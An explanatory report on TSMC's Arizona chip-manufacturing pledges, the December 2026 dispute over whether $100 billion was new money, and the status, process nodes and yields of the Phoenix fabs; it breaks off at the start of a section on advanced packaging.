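# TSMC's additional $100 billion for chip manufacturing in the United States

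## What TSMC does and how its Arizona plan grew

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, is building a cluster of factories in Phoenix, Arizona, and says it plans to invest $265 billion there. At a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke of investing another $100 billion. TSMC says this was the increase it had announced in July, which is already included in the $265 billion. The White House disagrees and maintains that the total is $365 billion, as Reuters reported in *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

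### Why chip designers depend on TSMC

Many of the companies best known for advanced chips design them but leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC's foundry customers include Apple, Nvidia and even Intel, which runs factories of its own, as Tang and Price noted in *TSMC will spend $100 billion to expand chip manufacturing in U.S* (2025). Most of TSMC's revenue now comes from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors. It brought in 66% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 22% from smartphones.

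That figure comes from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 July. On the call, Wei also explained why customers find it hard to leave. An analyst had asked about Samsung and Intel, the two other companies that offer foundry services for the most advanced chips. Wei answered that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", a line he credited to a customer. A designer has to learn the new foundry's technology, make test chips and work through the results with the foundry's engineers. The foundry then has to prepare enough capacity and bring it up to full output. Wei estimated that the whole process takes about five years, so a designer who starts switching now would finish in the early 2030s.

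Wei had an obvious interest in making the move sound hard, and the analyst who raised the matter pointed out that several American companies were already talking to TSMC's rivals. But the company's accounts give his argument some support. TSMC's second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, was 67.7%, and customers were asking for more chips than it could supply. Wei called the shortfall "a very big gap" but declined to put a number on it. Chen wrote in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026) that by October supply chain sources were hearing TSMC assert its bargaining power more and more openly.

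The shortage also makes customers compete for supply. An AI data centre uses accelerators, which do most of the calculation, and general-purpose processors that work alongside them. Wei said that TSMC makes nearly all of both, using the same kinds of advanced technology, and that it was working with customers on how to divide the supply among the different types. A new TSMC factory anywhere therefore matters to almost every company that designs AI chips, and a delay at one factory is hard for the others to make up.

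### Fabs, wafers, nodes and packaging

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. The wafers for advanced chips are 12 inches across, and each holds many chips. Companies measure a fab's size by the number of wafers it can process in a month. The number of saleable chips also depends on chip size and on the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A fab takes years to finish. Builders put up the shell and the cleanroom, then engineers install and tune the tools and do trial runs. Volume production, meaning regular output for customers, begins after that. Announcements often don't distinguish between these stages, so a fab described as "completed" may not have shipped any chips yet.

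A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes, from older to newer, are N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14. The company also uses names like "3-nanometer" and "2-nanometer", but the numbers no longer match the size of any part of the chip. A newer node gives customers more computing for the same electricity and space. TSMC expects A14, for example, to run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or to use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and to fit almost 20% more circuitry in the same area. Wei said that developing such a node, building the capacity and reaching full output now takes five to seven years. Which node a fab runs is as important as how many wafers it produces, because the designers of the most powerful chips want the newest node available.

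To turn finished wafers into AI processors, the maker has to cut them into chips and, for the largest processors, join several chips into one closely connected unit, usually logic chips with stacks of memory beside them. This joining step is called advanced packaging, and it needs its own plants and tools. TSMC's main version for AI processors is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). On the July call, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take on some of the work.

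### From one fab to twelve facilities

TSMC's Arizona plan began as a single fab. In its first announcement, dated 15 May, TSMC (2020) said the fab would use 5-nanometer technology and have a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. The company expected to spend about $12 billion on it from 2021 to 2029. It also said that American policies to make such a factory competitive would be "crucial to the success of this project".

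The second step came in December 2022, at a ceremony in Phoenix for the arrival of the first manufacturing tools. President Joe Biden and the heads of Apple, AMD and Nvidia attended. TSMC (2022) announced that it had started building a second fab, for 3-nanometer chips, and that the first would run N4, a refinement of the 5-nanometer generation. It said the two fabs would cost about $40 billion and together produce more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. By those figures, the plan's cost had risen faster than its capacity, from about $600,000 to about $800,000 per wafer of monthly output. The comparison is rough because the second fab uses a newer, more expensive node and the 2020 sum covered all spending on the project up to 2029. Still, it suggests that the total rose partly because the factories were more expensive, and not only because TSMC planned more of them.

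In April 2024, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to more than $65 billion. It added a third fab, for 2-nanometer or more advanced chips, and planned 2-nanometer technology alongside 3-nanometer in the second fab (TSMC, 2024). It announced the plan together with preliminary terms for a grant under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that funds chip factories. The US Commerce Department linked the two, saying that TSMC had agreed to raise its planned investment by $25 billion, according to Shepardson and Kelly in *TSMC wins $6.6 billion US subsidy for Arizona chip production* (2024).

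In March 2025, after Wei had appeared with President Donald Trump at the White House, TSMC (2025) announced that it intended to invest an additional $100 billion, bringing the total to $165 billion. The money was to pay for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research and development centre. Until then the plan had covered only fabs, which could make the silicon for an AI processor but could not turn it into a finished product. TSMC said the packaging plants would complete an American supply chain for AI chips.

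On the July 2026 call, Wei announced the latest increase, a further $100 billion for several more fabs at 2-nanometer and below and for more advanced packaging. Asked how many, he said "probably additional four or more", and he agreed with an analyst that this number included packaging plants as well as fabs. On the same day the U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), counted four additional facilities, which makes 12 fabs and packaging plants in all, and put the total investment at $265 billion. The City of Phoenix, in *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, described all four as fabs, which does not match Wei's answer. Wei attributed the increase to demand from American customers and support from federal, state and city governments, while the department credited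 a trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan had announced in January.

| Announcement | Pledged total | What the step added | Fabs and packaging plants planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | First fab | 1 |
| December 2022 | About $40 billion | Second fab | 2 |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Third fab | 3 |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre | 8 |
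| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four facilities, fabs and packaging plants together | 12 |

The production dates moved as well, first back and then forward:

- **First fab:** TSMC originally aimed for 2024. By the time of its April 2024 announcement the target was the first half of 2025, but the fab reached volume production in late 2024 after all.
- **Second fab:** the date slipped from 2026 to 2028. TSMC brought it forward to the second half of 2027 on its January 2026 earnings call, which SemiWiki quotes, and in October to the third quarter of that year, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会* (2026).

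TSMC's record in Arizona is therefore better than the slipped dates suggest. The first fab opened roughly when the company said in 2020 it would, and the second should run about a year behind the 2022 plan. But these are the oldest and smallest parts of the pledge, and the $200 billion TSMC has added since March 2025 has no comparable history to judge it by.

### Pledged, approved and spent

The sums in the table are pledges, which are publicly stated planned totals, not money spent or binding contracts. TSMC itself described its plans as an "intention" in 2020 and again in 2025. The first pledge covered 2021 to 2029, but the latest has no set period. When an analyst asked whether the new $100 billion would take three years or five, Wei replied that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and on customers' demand. If demand for AI chips fell, TSMC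 could stretch the programme over many more years without formally withdrawing any of the pledge.

Approval is a more definite step than a pledge. On 12 May 2026, TSMC's board approved the transfer of up to $20 billion in capital to TSMC Arizona, the subsidiary that owns the plants (TSMC, 2026). Large investments abroad also need clearance from Taiwan's government, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs cleared this one on 2 July. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026), the money is for one fab and one advanced packaging plant. The ministry's approval was its sixth for TSMC's American operations and brought the total cleared to $44 billion. That total had not changed by late September, two months after Wei raised the pledge, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026).

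Taiwan's government has cleared $44 billion, about a sixth of the $265 billion pledged. TSMC applies for clearance as it needs the money, and its Arizona subsidiary can also draw on loans, American grants and its own sales, so the rest is not necessarily in doubt. But the $44 billion is a better guide than the pledge to how much TSMC has so far committed from Taiwan.

The board also approves capital appropriations every quarter, and these cause more confusion. They are budgets for plants and tools across the whole company, and none of the money is specifically for Arizona. In 2026 they came to $44.96 billion in February, $31.28 billion in May, $29.44 billion in August and $40.93 billion in November, a total of about $146.6 billion (EconoTimes, *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion*, 2026). TSMC did not say which fabs or countries the February sum was for when the board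 approved it (Evertiq, *TSMC board approves $45 billion for capacity expansion*, 2026).

The last measure is capital expenditure, which is what a company spends in a period on plant, equipment and land. TSMC spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and in July it raised its full-year forecast to between $60 billion and $64 billion, again for all its sites. The forecast is less than half of what the board approved during the year, largely because the board approves money for long-term plans, while TSMC pays as builders finish their work and suppliers deliver the machines.

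The same dollar can appear in a pledge, an appropriation and capital expenditure. If TSMC buys a machine for its third Arizona fab, for example, the machine's price has been part of the pledge since April 2024. It becomes part of an appropriation when the board approves the purchase, and part of capital expenditure in the quarter when TSMC pays for the machine. Adding a pledge to an appropriation, or one year's pledge to the next year's spending, therefore counts some of the money twice.

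At its 2026 rate of capital spending, TSMC would need more than four years to spend the $265 billion it has pledged, even if all of that spending went to Arizona. It is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and another fab in Japan. But its spending is rising. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, told analysts in July that capital expenditure over the next three years would be far higher than over the past three, though he would not give a figure.

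## What was said on 4 December 2026 and whether the money is new

The two totals come from one short passage in Wei's speech at the Phoenix ceremony, where TSMC was starting work on its fifth fab. Before he spoke, there was little sign of disagreement about the total. A week earlier, Cirrone (2026), in *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*, had described the fifth phase as part of TSMC's $265 billion plan. The Associated Press gave the same total in *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026), which it updated at 3:09 pm Eastern time on the day of the ceremony, after Trump had begun to speak. Trump had apparently been using the figure too, judging by News Made Clear's *Trump touts TSMC’s $265bn US chip plan, announced in July* (2026), published at 2:32 pm. That article is a weak source, written by AI for a site that follows his social media posts, but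 it is consistent with the others.

### On the stage

The fullest account of Wei's speech is a Taiwanese report, 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026). Wei recalled meeting Trump at the White House in March 2025, when he promised to add $100 billion to an existing $65 billion, for a total of $165 billion. He then said he was there that day to announce another $100 billion. He joked that he had to add $100 billion every time they met, said this was a lot of money, and pulled a pained face at the president.

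*TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) gives an English version of the joke, "Every time if you meet with supporters, you need to add $100 billion". In the Taiwanese reports, Wei talks about meeting the president, which makes more sense. He doesn't mention July in any of these accounts.

According to 愛傳媒, Trump responded by telling the audience he had just heard that they were getting another $100 billion, so the trip had been well worth it. He said the total had been $265 billion and was now $365 billion. He asked why they didn't round it up to $400 billion, then added that he didn't want to seem to be pressuring anyone.

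Near the start of his own remarks, Trump called Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, up to the microphone, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). Lutnick told the crowd that Trump had sent him to make the deal with Taiwan that brought the investment to Arizona, and he twice put its size at $265 billion, the old total. According to 黃 (2026), in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*, Trump then leaned forward, put a hand on Lutnick's shoulder and said "365" in his ear. The audience laughed, and Lutnick apologised and changed the number. He then said he loved having Trump behind him, which The Independent quoted simply as praise for the president.

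The White House's larger total seems to have come from Trump's interpretation, on stage, of what Wei had said a few minutes before. Lutnick's mistake, if it was one, is good evidence for this. His department had announced the July increase together with the White House and credited it to the same deal with Taiwan. If TSMC had agreed to a further $100 billion before the ceremony, Lutnick would very probably have known and used the new total in his speech. Trump's remark that he had "just heard" about the money also suggests that the total was not prepared in advance.

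### How reporters came to describe a new commitment

*Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026), published by Fox Business at 5:27 pm Eastern time, gave $365 billion as the potential total. A week earlier, Fox Business had reported that the ceremony was part of the $265 billion plan. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026), published at 8:40 pm, went further and reported that the investment was in addition to the $265 billion TSMC had already committed. The next day, the Turkish state news agency put Trump's $365 billion total in a headline, *Trump, TSMC'nin ABD'deki toplam yatırımının 365 milyar dolara ulaştığını açıkladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026).

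The mistake was easy to make because Wei, TSMC's chief executive, had stood beside Trump and said he was announcing another $100 billion. A reporter who added that to TSMC's existing total of $265 billion would have got $365 billion, the number Trump had given. The match seemed to confirm the figure, but both numbers relied on the same sentence from Wei.

EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026), published at 6:33 pm, called the money additional in its headline but noted that the latest formal statements from TSMC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that had published the July announcement, still listed $265 billion. It therefore called $365 billion a "potential total" and added that TSMC had not published a spending schedule showing how to count the new money. Eighty minutes earlier, another EconoTimes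 story had tied the day's groundbreaking to the $100 billion commitment of 16 July.

Corrections were slow, at least in the early stories. Fox Business last changed its story at 6:25 pm and kept the $365 billion figure. SiliconANGLE, which published Deutscher's article, last changed it at 9:38 pm and kept the sentence about money "on top of" the $265 billion, although TSMC's denial had by then been public for most of an hour.

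### TSMC's denial and the White House's answer

Reuters had published TSMC's denial by 8:46 pm. "TSMC's official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion," the company told the agency by email. A spokesperson said Wei had already mentioned the $100 billion on the July earnings call.

The email covered only Arizona, but TSMC's other answers also rule out new money elsewhere in the United States. A TSMC public relations manager told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the company's American investment plan still totalled $265 billion and that it had not added another $100 billion, according to 愛傳媒. A TSMC spokesperson gave the same answer to the Arizona Republic, a Phoenix newspaper, according to 黃. TSMC therefore gave three news organisations the same total and did not suggest to any of them that Wei had made a new promise.

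愛傳媒's long summary of TSMC's press release about the ceremony does not mention a new $100 billion. It covers the guests, the 2,000-acre site, the process nodes TSMC plans to run there and the jobs the company expects to create. In it, Wei calls the project the largest foreign direct investment in American history and puts it at hundreds of billions of dollars, without an exact total. Another Taiwanese report on the announcement, 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026), put the investment at up to $265 billion.

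A company that had just decided to invest another $100 billion would normally lead its press release with the news, as TSMC did in March 2025. Still, if the December release had stated a clear total, reporters could have checked Wei's words against it, and TSMC could have avoided an evening of issuing denials.

When Reuters asked the White House to explain the difference, an official reaffirmed the $365 billion figure but, as far as Reuters reported, gave no reason. The Commerce Department also posted the larger total after the ceremony, according to 黃, although its secretary had first given the smaller one that afternoon.

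The administration then put the number in a formal release, The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026), published at 8:55 pm on 5 December. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reports that the White House said the expansion was part of a $365 billion investment and that the finished campus would have several chip factories and advanced packaging facilities. The release came a full day after TSMC's denial, which gave the White House time to check, so the number was not a simple slip of the tongue. Repeating it doesn't show that the money exists, though, because the administration has not said what the extra $100 billion would build or when TSMC agreed to it.

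### Adding up the pledges

Both sides accept the earlier increases in the total and disagree only on whether Wei's words on 4 December added anything to it.

| Step | TSMC's count | White House's count |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before March 2025 | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| March 2025 | + $100 billion | + $100 billion |
| July 2026 | + $100 billion | + $100 billion |
| 4 December 2026 | Nothing new | + $100 billion |
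| **Total** | **$265 billion** | **$365 billion** |

If Wei was repeating the July pledge, the White House's total includes that pledge twice, as part of the $265 billion and again as the day's announcement.

Wei's own account supports TSMC's count. He started from $65 billion, added $100 billion to reach $165 billion, and then announced $100 billion more, for a total of $265 billion. If he had meant a further increase, he would naturally have started from the $265 billion that TSMC had been quoting since July, and his account would have left out the July increase. His joke also fits, because he was counting the times he had met Trump. He had announced the July increase on a call with analysts, so he could present it to the president in person as the $100 billion for this visit.

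His wording in December was also very close to what he had said in July. The headline of Focus Taiwan's 16 July report, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026), would also have fit the December ceremony. Anyone who had missed the July call could not have told that it was the same money.

Reuters still counted 12 plants after the ceremony, as the U.S. Department of Commerce had in July. 黃 reached the same number with six fabs, two packaging plants and about four more fabs. At July's rate of four facilities for $100 billion, another $100 billion should have brought the total to about 16.

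The unchanged number of facilities doesn't by itself show whether the money is new, because the cost of TSMC's Arizona fabs has risen before. But for higher costs to explain the extra $100 billion, the average cost per facility would have had to rise by more than a third in under five months, from about $22 billion ($265 billion over 12 facilities) to about $30 billion ($365 billion over 12). Neither TSMC nor the White House has suggested such a rise. These averages are crude, because the plan also includes a research centre and the first fab is already running.

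One reason to think the money is new is that Wei said he was announcing another $100 billion, and the audience could reasonably believe him. He could also have given Trump a private assurance that TSMC was not ready to make public. The company has some reason to be cautious about its American total, since making chips abroad costs it more and lowers its margins. The White House had the opposite interest. The Associated Press described the speech as a chance for Trump to turn attention back to jobs and the economy after a week of bad news about Nvidia, and a surprise $100 billion serves that purpose better than a groundbreaking for a plan from July.

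The $100 billion was almost certainly the July money, announced a second time in front of the president. A private assurance from TSMC would explain why the White House has kept its figure, but there is no evidence of one, and it would be hard to reconcile with Lutnick's speech. It would also not be a pledge, because the only total TSMC has stated in public is $265 billion, which the White House can press TSMC to raise but can't raise itself.

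### What would show a real increase

A stock exchange filing from TSMC could overturn that conclusion. Its shares trade in Taipei and New York, and investors would expect a filing for a new commitment of $100 billion, which is well above the company's expected capital expenditure for all of 2026. A statement on an earnings call would also count, as it did in July, and so would a signed commitment from TSMC, if the US government holds one and publishes it.

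TSMC has probably not issued any such document, because its spokespeople would have contradicted it when they answered reporters on 4 December. Wei's next regular chance to address the question is the earnings call due in January 2027.

A board resolution would support the White House's figure only if it raised the planned total or paid for facilities beyond the 12 that TSMC has already announced. The existing $265 billion plan will itself require more capital transfers like the one in May, and more approvals from Taiwan's government. These would show that construction was going ahead, but they wouldn't be evidence of a larger pledge.

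## What is being built in Phoenix

TSMC plans to spend the $265 billion on 12 or more fabs and packaging plants and a research centre. By December 2026 it had started work on five fabs and one packaging plant, but only the first fab was making chips for customers.

The site has almost doubled in size since the start of 2026. TSMC says its original campus covers more than 1,100 acres. In January Wei said the company had acquired a large parcel of land for more flexibility to expand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). This land became the South Campus, which covers 900 acres, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that TSMC dedicated it at the December ceremony and now treats the two campuses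 as one 2,000-acre site.

| Facility | Process nodes | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | Making chips for customers | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Building finished, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth fab | Newer than A16, probably A14 | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No date |
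| Sixth fab | Newer than A16 | Planned | No date |
| First packaging plant | Not applicable | Early construction | Before 2029 |
| Second packaging plant | Not applicable | Planned | No date |
| Four facilities added in July 2026 | N2 or newer in the fabs | Planned | No date |
| Research centre | Not stated | Planned | No date |

### The fabs one by one

Apple is the first fab's largest customer. It expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for iPhones, iPads, Apple Watches and its other products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). One device can contain several of these chips, so the number of devices is smaller. AMD (2026) has tested its fifth-generation EPYC server processors made in Phoenix and confirmed that they work as designed.

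The second fab is the next to open. TSMC finished the structure in 2025 but began installing tools only in autumn 2026. DIGITIMES's *魏哲家涕淚終緩 台積電美國廠P2、P3、AP1進機時程首曝光* (2026) reported in July that installation would begin in the fourth quarter, and Wei told analysts on 15 October that it was under way. In 2024 TSMC planned to make both 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer chips in this fab, but its current timetable lists only N3, its 3-nanometer process.

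TSMC broke ground on the third fab in spring 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). The production target has become no more precise since. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* gave it as "towards the end of the decade", and TSMC's status page now gives "by the end of the decade", according to GeekRadar. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC would start installing tools in the third fab later that year. That timing matches the second fab's, so the report may have confused the two.

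AMD wants to make its sixth-generation EPYC processors in Arizona on TSMC's 2-nanometer process (N2). Unless TSMC puts N2 into the second fab, AMD will have to wait for the third. It already sells this generation, so the processors may be several years old by then. AMD has not announced a date for Arizona production.

Work on the fourth fab is at an early stage. In January TSMC was still applying for a permit. In April its executives told a conference in California that initial work had begun, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Wei said on an April 2025 earnings call that the third and fourth fabs would use N2 and A16, and the fifth and sixth more advanced nodes.

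TSMC has published neither a capacity nor a production date for the fifth fab. Its December announcement lists the nodes for the whole site (N4, N3, N2 and A14) without assigning A14 to a building, but the fifth fab is the obvious candidate given Wei's 2025 remark. The list omits A16, which TSMC still plans for the third fab. A16 builds on the same generation of transistors as N2, so TSMC probably counted the two together.

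### From groundbreaking to volume production

Builders put up the shell and the cleanroom, a sealed hall with filtered air, and install the lines that carry power, water, gases and chemicals to the chipmaking machines. At the first fab this work took about 20 months, from spring 2021 to December 2022, when TSMC held a ceremony for the first machines. The machines came from suppliers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. The stages overlap, because builders can finish one part of a cleanroom while engineers install machines in another.

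Engineers then connect the tools that print, etch and measure each chip's layers, and run test wafers through the line. Wei told analysts in October 2024 that the first fab had begun making engineering wafers that April, 16 months after the ceremony. A shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment had slowed this stage.

The last step before volume production is qualification. TSMC adjusts the process until the yield is high and steady, and each customer must check that its design works on the new line, even if TSMC already makes the same chip in Taiwan. The first fab took six to eight months to go from engineering wafers to volume production, which it reached about three and a half years after construction began. TSMC then raises output month by month towards full capacity, a phase called the ramp.

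TSMC had started building the second fab by December 2022, so it will have taken more than four and a half years if it opens on schedule. Much of the extra time compared with the first fab came from the gap between finishing the structure and bringing in the tools. The schedule then allows less than a year from the first tools to volume production, compared with about two years at the first fab.

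TSMC has reasons to expect a faster start this time. It has made N3 chips in Taiwan since late 2022, and it now has a trained workforce in Phoenix. Still, the third-quarter date leaves little time for delays. If the second fab took as long to open after its tools arrived as the first did, it would open in late 2028, the date TSMC gave before the January change.

By the same comparison, the fifth fab would reach volume production in mid-2030 at the first fab's pace, or in the second half of 2031 at the second fab's pace. TSMC could finish sooner than either date now that it has experienced builders on the site, or it could take longer if it leaves the shell empty until customers need the capacity.

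### How the 12 facilities divide

TSMC had already planned six fabs and two packaging plants before July 2026, so the final split depends on the four facilities added that month. The City of Phoenix describes all four as fabs, which would bring the site to ten fabs and two packaging plants. But TSMC, which will decide what to build, plans a mix. If it builds exactly four more facilities, including at least two fabs and one packaging plant, the site will have either eight fabs and four packaging plants or nine fabs and three packaging plants. The total could also exceed 12 facilities, because Wei said "four or more". EconoTimes reports a range from six to more than ten fabs, but more than ten would not fit within 12 facilities, because at least two of them are packaging plants.

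TSMC may not have settled the division yet. 三立新聞網's *台積法說／加碼千億後美國總共幾座廠？* (2026) reported that the four facilities were mainly meant to secure factory space, and that customers' orders would determine which nodes went into them. TSMC has said publicly only that the new fabs will use 2-nanometer technology or newer. Building the shells early makes sense for a company short of capacity, because a finished shell would save more than a year when an order arrived. But a new building in Phoenix may also stand empty for some time, as the second fab did.

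None of this includes a possible plant in Texas. According to 张, Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was evaluating sites there. GeekRadar describes the Texas proposal as a separate project that needs its own approvals.

### What changes from N4 to A14

A chip's transistors are tiny switches. In each one, a part called the gate controls whether current flows through a channel. As transistors shrink, the gate becomes less able to stop the current completely, and the current that leaks through wastes power. Much of the difference between TSMC's nodes comes from how their transistors limit this leakage.

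N4 and N3 use a design called FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. N2 replaces the fin with nanosheets, which are thin, stacked horizontal layers. The gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, so it controls the current better and reduces leakage. Designers can also use wider sheets where they need more current and narrower ones where they want to save power.

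A16 keeps the nanosheets but brings power in from the back of the wafer. In most chips, the wires that carry power share the front with the wires that carry signals. Moving the power wires to the back frees room on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. The benefit is greatest for large AI processors, which draw a lot of current, but the extra manufacturing steps make the wafer harder to produce.

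A14 uses second-generation nanosheets, and TSMC has announced two later variants, A13 and A12, according to 三立新聞網's *台積法說／再加碼1000億美元赴美 魏哲家曝理由*. The "A" stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer, so A14 is also called a 1.4-nanometer process. The first version of A14 leaves the power wiring on the front of the chip. A designer of a very large AI chip might therefore still prefer A16, although A14 is newer.

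| Node | Transistor | Power wiring | Speed gain at the same power | Power saving at the same speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | FinFET | Front | Small | Small | N5 |
| N3 | FinFET | Front | Up to 15% | Up to 30% | N5 |
| N2 | Nanosheet | Front | 10 to 15% | 25 to 30% | N3E, an improved N3 |
| A16 | Nanosheet | Back | 8 to 10% | 15 to 20% | N2P, an improved N2 |
| A14 | Second-generation nanosheet | Front | 10 to 15% | 25 to 30% | N2 |

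The percentages are TSMC's own targets, and real chips vary. A designer can take the speed or the power saving, or some of each, but not both in full. The gains multiply over generations. If N2 and A14 each cut power by 25 to 30%, a chip on A14 would need about half as much power as the same chip on N3E. A data centre operator with a limited electricity supply could then get almost twice as much computing from the same connection.

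The only fab operating in Phoenix makes N4 chips, while TSMC has made N2 chips in volume in Taiwan since the fourth quarter of 2025. The second Phoenix fab will narrow the gap but will still be a generation behind N2.

### Will Phoenix make the first 1.4-nanometer chips?

At the ceremony, Trump said the fifth fab would produce the world's first 1.4-nanometer chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026). 快科技's *魏哲家：每次见特朗普 台积电都要追加1000亿美元投资！* (2026) noted that TSMC has not confirmed it will make them in the United States before Taiwan.

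TSMC's schedule makes the claim very unlikely. Wei said in October that A14 would enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Risk production is an early stage in which customers can order chips before TSMC has fully proven the process. The company planned to break ground on an A14 fab in Taichung, in central Taiwan, on 5 November 2025 and start mass production there in the second half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground 1.4nm Taichung Fab on Nov. 5* (2025).

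The Taichung fab therefore has a 13-month head start. TSMC allowed just under three years to build it and start production, much less time than either of the first two Phoenix fabs took. Even at that speed, the fifth fab would not reach volume production until the second half of 2029 or the start of 2030. It would open before the Taichung fab only if it opened within about two years of its groundbreaking, or if Taichung were delayed by a year or more.

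TSMC could in theory install A14 in a Phoenix fab that it started earlier, but it has planned N2 and A16 for the third and fourth. Earlier processes also suggest a longer wait, since N3 will reach Phoenix almost five years after volume production began in Taiwan, and N2 may take about four. Trump's claim would be more plausible if he meant the first 1.4-nanometer chips that TSMC makes in the United States.

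The announcement added A14 to the processes TSMC plans for Phoenix. In October 2025, Taiwan's Economic Daily News had expected the Arizona site to concentrate on 2-nanometer and 1.6-nanometer chips while A14 stayed in Taiwan, TrendForce reported. AMD has said it plans to use A14 in Phoenix for future high-performance computing products. Neither company has given a date.

TrendForce also reported that A14 would not need High-NA EUV, the newest type of machine for printing circuit patterns. TSMC plans to adopt those machines in 2030. The first A14 lines can use a type of machine it already knows well, so equipment should not be a special obstacle.

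### How many wafers, and how many working chips

TSMC has given few capacity figures for Phoenix, and the most useful come from its 2020 and 2022 plans. Those plans imply about 20,000 wafers a month for the first fab and 30,000 for the second, if the plan for the first did not change in between. On its website, TSMC now promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month from the site, and it has published no figure for any fab after the second.

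Apple's order of 100 million chips probably takes up much of the first fab's capacity. At 20,000 wafers a month, the fab would process 240,000 a year. A wafer holds roughly 600 chips of one square centimetre, about the size of a phone processor. If all of Apple's chips were that size, they would need about 170,000 wafers, or 70% of the year's output. Some are smaller, so the real share is probably lower. AMD, Nvidia and the other customers have to share the rest until the second fab opens.

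The City of Phoenix expects about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below to be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are complete. Wei gave the same figure in 2025, when the plan had six fabs, so it is unclear whether the July increase is supposed to change it. The percentage can't be converted into a number of wafers because TSMC has not said how large its total capacity will be by then. The company expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

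The evidence on yields is positive but limited. The City of Phoenix describes the first fab's N4 yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. Rick Cassidy, who then led TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at similar fabs in Taiwan. Both sources want the project to succeed, and neither gave the underlying numbers. But Apple's large order would be hard to fill if many chips failed, so the first fab almost certainly works well.

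A fab that makes small chips well may have a lower yield, or share of working chips, on larger ones, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of phone-sized chips of one square centimetre would work, but only 45% of AI processors of eight square centimetres. If the defect rate rose to 0.15, the yield would fall to 86% for the phone chip and 30% for the AI processor. A difference between two fabs that Apple would hardly notice could therefore leave Nvidia with a third fewer working chips.

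In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors made in Phoenix, but they have not published yields for the processors. The second fab will be a harder test of whether TSMC can match its Taiwanese results in Arizona, because N3 is more complex than N4 and the Phoenix workforce has not yet run it in volume.

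## Packaging, the step that has kept Arizona chips dependent on Taiwan

The Blackwell wafer that Nvidia and TSMC celebrated in October 2025 needed several more steps before its chips could work as AI processors. Chips on a wafer fresh from the fab are untested, have no memory attached and cannot be plugged into a server. The central step is joining the chips to their memory with CoWoS, and in December 2026 Arizona still had no plant doing this in volume.

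### From wafer to processor

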